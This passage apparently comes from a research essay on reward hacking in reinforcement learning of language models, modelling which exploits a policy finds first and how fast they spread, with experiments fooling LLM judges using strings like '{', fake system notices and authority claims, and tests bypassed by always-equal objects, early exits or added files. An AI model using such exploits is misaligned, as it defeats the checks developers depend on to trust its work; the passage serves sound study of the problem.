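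A forecast based on the search cost of the full solution under the starting policy would have missed this. Predicting it would have required knowing the search cost of each rewarded step and how much each step lowered the search cost of the next.

Easier problems could replace partial credit, but only if they were related to the target problems. Training on another kind of pattern matching led to nearly complete success on the targets, while training on equally difficult number comparisons didn't help. We would expect this if the speed-up depends on shared information. Even with partial credit, the model never found a full solution on a harder family of problems.

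*What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) tested several methods meant for tasks where a model never earns a reward. Rewards stayed at zero with all of them, but mixing in easier examples worked. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) used a stronger model's worked solutions to only 20 problems at or slightly beyond the limit of what the models being trained could solve. They fine-tuned the models on these solutions before each of three rounds of reinforcement learning. Average pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points over the starting models, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points.

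### Combining old skills

The other reply to the sceptics is that a new strategy can be a combination of familiar ones. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* that language models acquire new skills during reinforcement learning by combining skills they already have.

Training on easier problems could make a solution much easier to find, even if the model has never produced it. Suppose a solution has ten steps and the model gets each one right with probability 1/4. The whole solution then has probability 2⁻²⁰, so finding it takes about a million attempts on average. If training raises each step's probability to 1/2, the solution's probability rises to 2⁻¹⁰ and the average falls to about a thousand attempts. An estimate based on the model's prior before training would be about 1,000 times too high.

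This calculation assumes that the steps are independent and that combining them adds no difficulty. *OMEGA* (2025) found that combining skills is often very hard. After reinforcement learning on separate mathematical skills, models often scored above 69% on each. If combining two skills added no difficulty, they should have solved nearly half of the problems that needed both, but they failed in almost all cases. Sun and colleagues had better results with programs that simulate bouncing balls. Their model went from near zero to 60–70% on several new combinations, perhaps because the parts of a program are easier to join than the steps of a mathematical argument. It still failed on problems that needed a different kind of solution.

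Models may first need some practice at combining skills. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning extended a model's ability to problems with three to five linked parts, but only if the earlier fine-tuning had included problems with two. Otherwise it brought no improvement, even though the model had the individual skills. The paper notes that this is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' results. In *Composition-RL* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model scored 74% on chains of three problems after reinforcement learning on linked pairs, compared with 46% after training on single problems. That is a large gain, but a model that already scores 46% isn't learning to do something it almost never did before.

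How the parts of a solution fit together also affects the order in which models learn. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) studied the same arithmetic game as Khalifa and colleagues, but without the opportunity to cheat. Models learned expressions that divide the work evenly between two parts before they learned long chains of dependent steps. Knowing how much search each step takes would therefore not be enough to predict the order.

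The two sides disagree less than it first seems. Yue and colleagues show that ordinary training on final answers often concentrates on what a model can already do. The replies mostly change the rewards, the examples or the order of the tasks, which provides the missing information. Yue and colleagues also found that models trained on a stronger model's solutions could solve problems the original models could not. Most of these experiments used models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, so they don't settle what much larger models can discover for themselves.

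### Solutions close to the starting policy

Even when training changes the prior, the starting policy may influence which successful strategy the model learns. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on language and robotics models. Both methods did about equally well on the new task, but reinforcement learning preserved more of the model's earlier abilities. They conclude that, among the many ways to solve a task, reinforcement learning is biased toward those closest to the original policy. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) attributes the reduced forgetting to the model learning from its own samples.

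The distance here is *KL divergence*. If π₀ is the starting policy and π the new one, we can measure it in bits as

KL = Σ π(s) · log₂(π(s)/π₀(s)),

where the sum is over strategies. If the new policy always uses one strategy s, this reduces to −log₂ π₀(s), which is simply that strategy's description length. In the coding example, a policy that always hard-codes is therefore 6 bits from the start.

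The policy that always passes and is closest to the prior keeps all three strategies in their original proportions. It hard-codes 93% of the time, solves the problem 6% of the time and edits the grader 1% of the time. Its KL divergence from the prior is 5.9 bits. Because KL divergence does not depend on running time, the honest solution remains more likely than the edit, even though the edit has a tenth of its search cost. An agent may therefore find one exploit first because it is quick to try, and later rely on another strategy that was more probable at the start.

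Shenfeld and colleagues studied forgetting rather than exploits, so applying their principle to reward hacking is an extrapolation, but it fits what happened to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in Countdown-Code. Supervised fine-tuning can move a policy arbitrarily far from the original, and in Countdown-Code it introduced a particular way of cheating. Reinforcement learning then made that method dominant instead of finding a different one. We would need to measure the prior after fine-tuning to forecast such a case, because the original model's probabilities would make the exploit look much harder to find than it had become.

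## Which exploit is found first

A flawed reward function may have many exploits. Which one takes over first depends on both whether the policy tries it and how readily the reward function gives it a high score, so we need to measure both the policy and the reward function to predict it.

### The argument from exposure

The argument rests on four premises:

1. Attempts at an exploit arrive in proportion to its prior probability. If each training step uses N responses and the starting policy gives exploit i probability pᵢ, it makes about N·pᵢ attempts per step.
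2. The reward accepts a share aᵢ of those attempts.
3. Training reinforces the accepted attempts.
4. The prior changes little before the first takeover.

The expected number of rewarded attempts per step is then

rᵢ = N · pᵢ · aᵢ,

which is the exploit's *exposure*. The exploit with the highest exposure collects rewards fastest, so it should take over first. This conclusion also depends on an assumption that is easy to miss, namely that every exploit needs about the same number of rewards to take over.

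Exposure is closely related to search cost. An agent that samples needs 1/(pᵢaᵢ) attempts on average to earn a reward from exploit i, and exposure is N divided by this number. Unlike search cost, exposure doesn't depend on running time, because a training step uses a fixed number of responses, however long they are. This can change the order in which strategies appear. Suppose N is 256 and the checker accepts every attempt at the three strategies in the coding example. Hard-coding then earns an average of 4 rewards per step, solving the problem earns 0.25, and editing the grader earns 0.0625. Levin search finds the edit before the honest solution because edits are quick, but this kind of training rewards the honest solution four times as often as the edit.

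The third premise leads to an exploit only if the policy can learn to trigger the error. *Checking the Checkers* points out that a policy can learn this when the error depends on the response, such as on a keyword, but not when the error is random. It cites an experiment that flipped the rewards for 40% of the training questions. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.82% to 72.02% on a set of mathematics problems, compared with 75.85% when the rewards were correct.

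### One reward or several hundred?

If a single reward were enough for a takeover, luck would often decide the winner. Let qᵢ = pᵢaᵢ be the chance that a response earns a reward through exploit i, and let Q be the sum of these chances over all exploits. Exploit i earns the first reward if some number n of responses earn nothing from any exploit and the next one succeeds through i. Adding up the cases gives

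qᵢ · (1 + (1 − Q) + (1 − Q)² + …) = qᵢ/Q = rᵢ / Σr,

where Σr is the total exposure. With two exploits whose exposures are 3 and 2, the favourite earns the first reward only 60% of the time.

Suppose an exploit takes over once it has earned k rewards. After 2k − 1 rewards in total, exactly one of the two exploits has at least k, and that exploit has won. If each reward goes to the favourite with probability 0.6, the favourite wins 81% of races to 10 rewards and loses fewer than one in a million races to 300. An exploit with only a 10% lead in exposure earns the first reward 52% of the time but wins about 88% of races to 300.

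These figures overstate the reliability somewhat, because each reward makes an exploit more frequent, so an early lead grows. Chance can also decide whether any exploit takes over. *Checking the Checkers* describes ten training runs against the same judge with different random seeds. Five collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted.

### Fourteen ways to fool a judge

When no simple program can check an answer, developers often have a language model judge it against a reference solution. Some of these judges accept a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:" as the correct answer to a math problem. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested whether exposure predicts which of these flaws a policy will exploit. They studied 14 patterns, including gibberish, fake system notices, claims of authority and "proofs" with no content.

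The policy was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small model that almost never produced the patterns by itself. Of its 174,760 responses to candidate problems, 19 contained one. With 256 responses per training step, the exposure would be below 0.03 even if a judge accepted every response that contained a pattern.

The researchers therefore raised the propensities by fine-tuning. They took 2,000 of the model's own correct answers and replaced some with the patterns, so that each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples. They fine-tuned three versions of the model, rotating the percentages so that each pattern appeared once at each level. A judge's acceptance rate for a pattern stayed the same across the versions while the propensity changed, which separates the effects of the two.

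Before reinforcement learning, they measured each judge's acceptance rates on 471 problems and each version's propensities from 4,000 responses. They then trained with GRPO for 300 steps, with the judge as the only reward. They dated an exploit's onset to the point where the rate of wrong answers that used it and fooled the judge had risen by at least five percentage points, if the next evaluation confirmed the rise.

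The 36 main runs used seven judges. Twenty-four runs combined four judges with hard and easy problems and the three versions of the model, nine used the other three judges on hard problems, and three were controls without planted patterns. Exploitation occurred in 12 runs, and in all 12 the first pattern to take hold had the highest exposure. It had the highest acceptance rate in only six of these runs, the highest propensity in only two, and neither in five.

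Lyu and colleagues also tested how well each measure separates exploited patterns from unexploited ones. They used AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen exploited pattern scores higher than a randomly chosen unexploited one, so guessing gives 0.5. On the 24 runs with the first four judges, AUROC was 0.974 for exposure, 0.937 for acceptance rate, 0.847 for propensity, and 0.379, worse than guessing, for the judge's overall accuracy. On the three further judges, it was 0.995 for exposure and 0.979 for acceptance rate, a gap that could be due to chance. Acceptance rate does well on this test partly because many patterns fool a given judge so rarely that they are easy to rule out. Picking the exploited pattern from those that remain is harder, and the difference between exposure and acceptance rate was much clearer there.

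The results also explain an odd finding from earlier work that a policy exploited a more accurate judge but not the less accurate model from which that judge was derived. The more accurate judge accepted "{" on 63% of problems and "Thought process:" on 61%, while the original accepted them on 13% and 37%. On hard problems, the policy exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the original in one. A judge can be very accurate on ordinary answers and still often wrongly accept answers that almost nobody submits.

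### Two patterns at a time

The planted patterns together made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples, far more contamination than one would expect in practice. In each of six more runs, the researchers planted only two patterns, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. They chose pairs in which one pattern had the higher propensity and the other had the higher acceptance rate, and recorded their forecasts before training. Each pair below lists the winner first.

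| Patterns | Propensity | Acceptance rate | Exposure | Forecast onset (90% window) | Actual onset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim of authority, empty proof | 2.13%, 0.59% | 61%, 90% | 3.33, 1.35 | 82 (44–153) | 60 |
| Claim of authority, empty proof | 2.16%, 0.39% | 61%, 90% | 3.37, 0.89 | 81 (43–151) | 50 |
| "{", "Thought process:" | 2.46%, 0.66% | 69%, 86% | 4.33, 1.46 | 62 (33–117) | 40 |
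| "{", "Thought process:" | 2.58%, 0.56% | 69%, 86% | 4.55, 1.24 | 59 (32–111) | 40 |
| Empty proof, fake system notice | 1.40%, 1.87% | 90%, 30% | 3.23, 1.43 | 84 (45–158) | 60 |
| Empty proof, fake system notice | 1.59%, 2.02% | 90%, 30% | 3.66, 1.55 | 74 (40–139) | 50 |

In every run, the agent first found the pattern with the higher exposure. Predictions based on acceptance rate alone would have been wrong in the first four runs, and predictions based on propensity alone would have been wrong in the last two. The agent found a claim of authority before the empty proof in one pairing, and the empty proof before a fake system notice in another, although the same judge accepted the empty proof 90% of the time in both.

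The forecast onsets come from a curve that Lyu and colleagues fitted to the first takeovers in the main runs. If t is the onset step and r the exposure,

t ≈ 281 / r^1.03,

so doubling the exposure roughly halves the wait. This is what we'd expect if a takeover needs a roughly fixed number of rewards, but the number varied a good deal. Exploits in the main runs had collected between 234 and 804 rewards by onset. The curve may not apply to other kinds of training, since Deng and colleagues found that a higher starting rate of cheating didn't always bring an earlier onset.

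The fourth premise is only roughly true. In the main runs, winners collected rewards at 1.2 to 2.6 times their initial exposure, because they were already becoming more frequent. In the two-pattern runs, the range was 2.1 to 3.4 times, so all six takeovers came before the middle of the forecast window. The predicted order can still be right if the leading exploit speeds up at least as much as its rivals.

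No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took over in the main runs. Of the 21 runs with planted patterns and hard problems, 13 had a pattern at or above this level. A pattern took over in 12 of those 13 runs and in none of the other eight. Longer training would presumably lower the threshold.

This is strong evidence about a narrow setting. All the runs used one small model, mathematics problems with whole-number answers and patterns that the researchers already knew about. A larger model might find exploits outside their list. The 12 main runs with exploitation started from only three fine-tuned versions of the model. Counting each version once and adding the two-pattern runs gives nine starting points. Exposure correctly predicted the winner at all nine, acceptance rate alone at two and propensity alone at four. The planting shows that propensity matters, but it doesn't show where a policy's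 propensities come from in ordinary training.

### Why the takeovers happened on hard problems

All the takeovers in the main runs happened on hard problems, which the original model had solved once or twice in eight attempts. On easy problems, which it had solved five to seven times, no pattern took over, even with exposures of up to 9.4. The judges accepted 14.7% of pattern responses on both kinds of problem, so they were no stricter on the easy ones.

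This happens because GRPO compares attempts at the same problem. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of all responses to hard problems and nearly two thirds of responses to easy ones. Relative to the other attempts, an accepted exploit therefore scored about 2.6 times as high on a hard problem as on an easy one.

Rejected attempts count against the exploit. If the judge accepts a share q of all responses and a share a of attempts at the exploit, the average score of an attempt is proportional to

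(a − q) / √(q(1 − q)).

If the judge accepts a pattern 61% of the time, the expression gives about +0.98 on hard problems with q = 0.21 and −0.06 on easy problems with q = 0.64. Training therefore slightly discourages the pattern on the easy problems, even though the judge usually accepts it. The third premise should be that training reinforces an exploit to the extent that it does better than the policy's other responses.

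Lyu and colleagues multiplied this expression by propensity to get a refined score. The refined score gave the same winners as exposure in the main and two-pattern runs. It raised the AUROC from 0.974 to 0.993, mostly because it was lower for the patterns that failed on easy problems. The hard and easy problems came from different mixes of sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole contrast.

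### Takeovers after the first

The same formula explains why the first pattern to take hold doesn't always last. In three of the four two-pattern runs where the first pattern had the lower acceptance rate, the second took hold 10, 20 or 130 steps later and had replaced the first by step 300.

At the start of the first run in the table, the judge accepted about 22% of responses. Claims of authority beat this average by 39 percentage points and empty proofs by 68, but the policy produced claims of authority 3.6 times as often, so they gained more in total. Once nearly every response is a claim of authority, the average acceptance rate approaches 61% and another such claim gains almost nothing. An empty proof would still beat the average by 29 points if the policy produced one, but in that run it had stopped doing so and kept making claims of authority. In the second run the policy still produced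 empty proofs, and they became the main exploit.

In all six runs with a second takeover, including those from the main experiment, the later pattern had a higher acceptance rate than the earlier one. Exposure under the starting policy therefore predicts only the first takeover. To predict the next, we would have to measure the propensities again.

### Exploits that accompany good answers

Learning to solve a task legitimately can also change how likely a model is to use an exploit before the exploit has earned many rewards. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained models on arithmetic with a checker that accepted any answer containing a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the model put it in front of mostly correct reasoning, and its accuracy plateaued at a moderate level. When the word was "python", the model wrote code, made up the output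 and ended with almost no correct answers.

They then tried many three-token phrases and measured whether responses with each phrase were better or worse than average by the true standard. Common phrases took over whether they accompanied good or bad answers. Rare phrases tended to spread if they accompanied good answers, because training on correct answers made them more common, while those that accompanied bad answers became rarer and had no effect. Two exploits can therefore appear equally often at the start but differ greatly in how likely they are to spread.

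Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found a pattern similar to Egashira and colleagues' with judges that score open-ended writing. They gave a judge one artificial bias per run, such as a bonus for certain words or for self-praise, and trained Qwen3-4B against it. The policy exploited the bias in six of eight combinations of bias and task, starting between steps 68 and 478. For each task, exploitation began earlier when the biased feature correlated more strongly with good answers during the first 60 steps. The policy began exploiting the bonus for certain words at step 116 on a task where those words were slightly more common in good answers, and at step 460 on one where they were much less common. Six runs are too few to establish what caused the difference in timing.

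The policy never exploited the other two combinations, a bonus for blessings in an instruction-following task and a bonus for a particular format in health advice. Wang and colleagues suspect that these features were too rare in their tasks for the policy to find in the time available, which would be consistent with low exposure.

### What follows a patch

If developers block the exploit most likely to be found first, its acceptance rate drops to zero. The other exploits' exposures don't change, so the second most likely exploit becomes the most likely.

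AI safety researchers raised a related concern long before these experiments. According to *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, penalising an agent's preferred plan may lead it to a very similar plan that just avoids the penalty. In the article's example, an AI whose goal is to make people happy plans to give them heroin. When its programmers forbid this, it turns to cocaine, then to a new drug they haven't forbidden, and later to paying people to administer heroin.

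Arbital predicts that this will happen when an agent searches for anything that meets its goal, the options are too varied to list, and the designers can't state exactly what they value. In noughts and crosses, we can forbid the centre square and check that no other square is nearly equivalent, but we can't check every way to influence a person's brain like this.

In the comments, Paul Christiano largely agrees but doubts that people will build such systems. He thinks maximising a goal and adding penalties for bad solutions is so clearly doomed that sensible designers will try something else. Current practice is closer to Arbital's story than he expects. Deng and colleagues describe a loop in which researchers detect an exploit, intervene and then watch for new ones.

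"Nearest" should mean different things for different searchers. *nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* describes the AI as choosing a strategy as close as possible to the banned one. For a policy in training, the next exploit is the one with the highest remaining exposure, whether or not it resembles the last. It often does, because similar exploits can have similar probabilities. If there are 256 equally likely ways to edit the grader and a patch blocks one, grader editing keeps 255/256 of its exposure. But if a patch blocks all of them, the next exploit may have nothing to do with the grader.

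Lyu and colleagues tested this by repeating four runs with one pattern blocked. They chose runs where exposure and acceptance rate would predict different winners after the block. In two runs they blocked the pattern with the highest acceptance rate, which hadn't won the original run, and the original winner won again. In a third they blocked the original winner, and the pattern with the second-highest exposure won. Exposure predicted the winner in these three runs but not in the fourth, and acceptance rate didn't predict it in any of the four.

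The forecast failed in the other run where the researchers blocked the previous winner. Exposure favoured the fake system notice, but the judge accepted it 30% of the time, compared with 26% for all responses, so the notice gained almost nothing from training. A claim of authority won instead, although it ranked third by exposure. The refined score, which corrects for the average response, ranked it second and so would also have made the wrong prediction. In the two runs with a blocked winner, the next takeover came only 10 and 20 steps later than the original one.

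### Closing two loopholes out of three

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, blocked exploits after a model had already learned to cheat. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct on programming problems whose tests had three loopholes. A program could return an object that counts as equal to anything it is compared with, make the test run exit early, or add a file that changes how the tests work.

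At step 180, about 40% of the model's attempts were cheating. The researchers then made three copies of the model and closed a different pair of the three loopholes for each, without telling the model. Sixty steps later, the exploit that still worked appeared in 61%, 54% and 49% of the copies' attempts, and accounted for 85% to 91% of the cheating in each copy. With all three loopholes open, cheating levelled off at about 65%, so closing two of them did very little to reduce it.

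This experiment shows how quickly a policy can move to an exploit it already has some tendency to use. Only one known exploit still worked in each copy, so the experiment doesn't test whether exposure predicts which of several exploits would be found first.

Beigi and colleagues think training taught the model something more general than three specific exploits. They call this PRIME and define it as the ability to judge whether a program solves the task, predict whether the tests will accept it, and work out how to exploit any difference. They measured it by showing the model fixed examples of cheating and asking it about each point. The three abilities passed a set level at about steps 27, 47 and 103, while sustained cheating began at step 164. Some checkpoints scored high on all three but cheated in fewer than 5% of attempts, so they would have looked safe if judged only by their current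 exploits. Twenty steps later, the average cheating rate was 37%.

The researchers also gave one copy a correct reward. Its cheating fell from 40% to 3%, but its PRIME score hardly changed. When they restored the flawed tests after 80 steps, cheating returned to 25% within 22 steps, compared with 164 steps the first time. They take this as a sign that the ability had survived. Part of the explanation may simply be that an exploit that still appears in 3% of attempts is easy to find again, since finding it takes only about 5 bits of search.

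An intervention gives their account some further support. Removing the activity associated with the three abilities from the network's internal state reduced cheating by 26 percentage points and hardly changed ordinary coding accuracy, but it also produced more ordinary failures on the flawed tests.

### Evolution favours what arrives first

Evolution searches without gradients, and it too can settle on a common solution before it finds a better one. *The arrival of the frequent* (Schaper and Louis, 2014) models populations whose genetic sequences mutate at random. Many sequences produce the same physical form, and some forms are produced by vastly more sequences than others.

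Let φ be the chance that a mutation turns the current form into a particular new one. In a population of N individuals, with sequences of L letters and a mutation rate of μ per letter, the new form appears about NLμφ times per generation. This is the counterpart of N·pᵢ, the number of attempts per training step. In a population with many different sequences, the median time to discovery is

T = ln 2 / (NLμφ).

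The constants differ in more uniform populations, but T is still proportional to 1/φ.

One test of this used RNA, a molecule that folds into different shapes depending on its sequence. The roughly one trillion possible 20-letter sequences fold into only 11,219 shapes. Starting from one common shape, simulated populations found the most frequent alternatives in about 1,000 generations. After two billion generations, they had still missed over 42% of the shapes that a single mutation could in principle reach.

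In another simulation, two new shapes were both fitter than the original, but mutations produced one of them about 45 times as often as the other. The common shape was much more likely to spread through the whole population, even when the rare one was considerably fitter. Fitness plays a role similar to the acceptance rate, because a fitter mutant has a better chance of leaving descendants. The common shape can spread even more often than we'd expect from multiplying its arrival rate by that chance, because a population that stays on one sequence for a long time keeps producing the same mutants, giving a common shape several opportunities in quick succession.

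Schaper and Louis distinguish this from "survival of the flattest", in which a form persists at high mutation rates because few mutations damage it. That effect determines which form lasts once both have appeared, but in their simulations the fitter form often lost because it appeared too late or not at all.

Later work suggests that the effect matters outside simulations. *Phenotype Bias Determines How Natural RNA Structures Occupy the Morphospace* reports that picking sequences at random, without selection, predicts the frequencies of RNA shapes in nature very well. *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection* describes evidence from RNA, protein complexes and a gene network that the common forms tend to be simple, as we'd expect if short descriptions are more probable.

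The population's current position also matters. Some shapes had many sequences but could not be reached from the starting shape by a single mutation, so their overall frequency poorly predicted when they would appear. No single mutation connected the two fitter shapes, so a population with the common shape was stuck on the lower fitness peak. Lyu and colleagues' policies could move from a first exploit to a second with a higher acceptance rate only while they still occasionally produced the second.

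## How long an exploit takes to spread through training

Levin search stops at the first success, so T/P covers the whole time it takes to find a strategy. A policy in training needs more than one success before an exploit becomes common, because one rewarded use makes the next only slightly more likely. We can divide the time this takes into *discovery*, which ends when the policy first earns a reward from the exploit, and *growth*, which lasts until the exploit is common.

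Discovering an exploit often takes less time than its subsequent spread. In the coding example, the agent edits the grader once in 4,096 attempts, so with 256 attempts per training step the first edit comes after 16 steps on average. But the exploits that took over in Lyu and colleagues' main runs had collected at least 234 rewards by onset. At the starting rate, 234 edits would take about 3,700 steps. The actual time would be shorter because edits become more frequent during training, and how much shorter depends on how strongly each step reinforces them.

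### A policy with one adjustable number

Suppose a policy has only two options. With probability p it uses an exploit and earns a reward of 1, and otherwise it earns nothing. Its single parameter θ is a *logit*, the logarithm of the odds:

θ = ln(p/(1 − p)).

At θ = 0 the policy uses the exploit half the time. A probability of 0.01 corresponds to θ = −4.6 and 0.001 to θ = −6.9, so an exploit that is ten times rarer starts only 2.3 units lower. This model leaves out chance, competing exploits, honest solutions and differences between prompts.

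Plain policy gradient changes θ in proportion to the slope of the average reward. The average reward is p, and its slope with respect to θ is p(1 − p), so with learning rate η

dθ/dt = η · p(1 − p).

For a rare exploit the push is only about ηp, because so few attempts earn anything. Integrating from the starting value up to θ = 0 gives the time to reach one half,

t = (1/η) · [(1 − p)/p + 2 ln((1 − p)/p) − p/(1 − p)],

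where p is now the starting probability. The first term dominates when p is small, so the time grows like 1/p.

GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In a very large group this is √(p(1 − p)), which leaves a push of η√(p(1 − p)) and a time of

t = (2/η) · [√((1 − p)/p) − √(p/(1 − p))],

or roughly 2/(η√p). If each step instead moved the logit by the same amount η, the time would be (1/η) · ln((1 − p)/p), which grows only like log(1/p).

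| How the logit moves | Growth of the wait for small p | Time from p = 0.01 | Time from p = 0.001 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain policy gradient | 1/p | 108 | 1,013 | 9.4 |
| GRPO, very large groups | 1/√p | 20 | 63 | 3.2 |
| GRPO, groups of eight | 1/p | 44 | 387 | 8.9 |
| Steps of constant size | log(1/p) | 4.6 | 6.9 | 1.5 |

The times are in units of 1/η, so their ratios matter more than the times themselves. With plain policy gradient or groups of eight, an exploit that starts at 0.1% spends 89% of the time getting to 1%. Someone watching the run would notice almost nothing for most of it, then see the exploit take over quickly.

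As an exploit gets rarer, the number of rewards needed grows much less than the time. With plain policy gradient, the number is proportional to ln((1 − p)/p) + 1 − p/(1 − p), which is 5.6 for p = 0.01 and 7.9 for p = 0.001. The rarer exploit needs 1.4 times as many rewards but takes nine times as long to collect them. This helps explain why a roughly fixed number of rewards, as in Lyu and colleagues' timing curve, leads to a wait of about 1/exposure.

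### Small groups bring back the long wait

Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, show that such training rules maximise different functions of the success probability p. Plain policy gradient maximises p, and GRPO with large groups maximises roughly 2 arcsin √p. If GRPO divided by the variance instead of the standard deviation, it would maximise roughly the log-odds, and a single logit would move in steps of constant size. They see no general reason to prefer one function to another. *VSPO* (2026) proves a logarithmic bound for an idealised GRPO that uses exact averages instead of sampled groups. There, the log-ratio between the best response and any other changes by at least a fixed amount per step.

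The number of training steps an exploit takes to spread can grow only logarithmically with 1/p even when the number of attempts grows in proportion to 1/p. Davis and Recht also analyse a method that samples until it has enough successes and then trains only on those. This method maximises log p, so every update is nearly full size even when the exploit is very rare. But each success takes 1/p attempts on average. In the one-logit model, the method needs the same total number of attempts as plain policy gradient, because both move θ only on successes, and by the same amount.

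Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, shows where the shorter 1/√p wait comes from. When GRPO uses the true average and standard deviation, a rarer success gets a higher score, √((1 − p)/p), which is 9.9 for p = 0.01 and 31.6 for p = 0.001. A real group limits this score. In a group of eight, it can't exceed √7, or 2.65, even if the exploit has a probability of one in a million.

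Mroueh also derives how the success probability changes from one iteration to the next, and proves that it settles above its starting value if that value isn't zero. The derivation treats each iteration as finding the best policy for the current scores, subject to a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, rather than as taking one gradient step. With a penalty weight of 1, a single iteration takes the success probability from 0.001 to almost 1, so we can't use this result to estimate how many gradient steps to expect.

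Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, work out the update for groups of any size. If k of G attempts earn the reward, the update in the one-logit model is

√(k(G − k))/G.

In a group of G attempts, a rare exploit nearly always appears once or not at all. It appears once with probability about Gp, and the update is then √(G − 1)/G, so the average push is about p√(G − 1). Because the push is proportional to p, the wait is again proportional to 1/p. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) also proves that the signal vanishes linearly as successes become rare. In groups of eight, there is no update because every attempt fails 92% of the time for p = 0.01 and 99.2% of the time for p = 0.001.

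According to *Prompts Live on an Arc* (2026), the large-group behaviour breaks down within about 1/√G of the ends of the arcsin √p scale, where G is the group size. For small p, that means a success probability below roughly 1/G. With groups of eight, the limit is about 12.5%, so the 1/√p law hardly applies to rare exploits. For the law to apply to an exploit with a success probability of 0.1%, groups would need to have a thousand or more samples.

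Bay and Yearick checked their formulas in a simulation of 6,000 prompts, each with its own logit and a starting success rate drawn from real mathematics problems. The share of groups with no update matched the formula almost perfectly. After 150 steps with groups of eight, GRPO had raised the average success rate on the hardest quarter of prompts to 99%, compared with 88% without dividing by the standard deviation. The division therefore helps reinforce rare successes even in small groups. In the table, it shortens the wait by a factor of about 2.5 but doesn't change how the wait grows as p falls. Because a language model's prompts share parameters, the simulation checks the arithmetic but not whether the formulas hold for a language model.

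### Rewarding a hidden word

Prime Intellect measured how long an exploit takes to spread in a small language model, Meta's Llama 3.2 1B. It trained the model to write a story about an ancient forest and rewarded it for using one word that the prompt never mentioned. Each run used a different word.

| Hidden word | Share of stories with the word before training | Rewarded stories per step at the start | Steps until half the stories had it |
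|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 83.59% | 107 | 0 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 10 | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 2 | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 0.6 | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 0.4 | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | 0.2 | Over 100 (47.7% at step 100) |

Prime Intellect describes the relationship as log-linear for starting rates above about 1%, with each doubling of the rate saving three to five training steps. This resembles the model with steps of constant size, which predicts that "midnight" would take 1.7 times as long as "forgotten". Plain policy gradient predicts 4.3 times, and the actual ratio was 1.6. But only three words had starting rates in this range, and one of them was already in most of the stories.

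Overall, the wait rises faster as the rate falls below 1%, although Prime Intellect says that the relationship flattens there. Each halving of the rate from "midnight" down to "ocean" adds about 15 steps. "Ocean" and "copper" took about the same time, but the single halving from "copper" to "Tuesday" more than doubles the wait.

The rates at the bottom of the table are also very uncertain. All six rates in the table match whole-number counts out of 640 stories (535, 50, 10, 3, 2 and 1). If they come from those counts, "Tuesday" had appeared once, and its true rate could be anywhere from about 0.004% to 0.9%. One, two and three occurrences are too few to tell a 1/p law from a 1/√p law.

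After training on "Tuesday", the share of stories containing "iron" rose by 20 percentage points and the share containing "seven" rose by 12, while "crystal" and "lantern" became less common. Prime Intellect suggests that the model had moved from atmospheric fairy tales to more specific adventure stories, where a named day fits better. Training on "copper", which fits easily into a forest story, had almost no such side effects. A model with a single logit can't represent a policy that makes a word more likely by changing the kind of story it writes.

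### Competition from the task itself

In other runs, Prime Intellect gave the model a list of checkable constraints, such as avoiding commas and writing exactly five sentences. The reward was a weighted mixture of the score on these constraints and a bonus for the hidden word "silver".

| How the constraints counted | Score on the constraints | Steps until half the responses had "silver" |
|---|---|---|
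| Must meet every one | Stuck near 0 | 38 |
| Only the easiest one | Perfect from the start | 47 |
| Must meet any one | Perfect from the start | 51 |
| Average over all | Rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average over seven | Rose from 0.72 to 0.9 | 77 |

The word spread more slowly when the model could make steady progress on the task. We would expect this from how GRPO scores responses. Suppose the word adds 0.2 to the reward and appears in one of eight responses. If the responses are otherwise equally good, the one with the word scores +2.65. If the rest of their reward varies with a standard deviation of 0.3, the word contributes only about +0.57. A task that the model cannot do or has already solved produces little variation, so the bonus dominates the score.

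A new rule can speed up the exploit it forbids. When Prime Intellect banned the letter "v", which "silver" contains, the constraints became harder to satisfy and the word spread more readily. Telling the model not to write about metals also seemed to speed up the spread, as the word took off at step 41 with the instruction and step 64 without it. In a model with three billion parameters, it took off at step 53 with the instruction and step 66 without it.

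Prime Intellect reports one figure for each condition and mentions no repeated runs, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

### What 325 runs show

Deng and colleagues repeated their training runs, which shows how large such chance differences can be. For *SimHack* they trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters on programming problems, in 325 runs covering 33 combinations of settings. In 305 runs the model could write its own version of the function that tested its code, and in the other 20 it could pass by hard-coding the examples in the prompt.

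They used some of these runs to build a simulator. For each problem, it tracks the probabilities of a correct answer, a cheat and anything else. It samples attempts at random, scores each against other attempts at the same problem, as GRPO does, and updates the logits. Additional learned parameters set how much a rewarded cheat on one problem changes the logits of the others. The simulator resembles the one-logit model but adds randomness, honest solutions and about a thousand connected problems.

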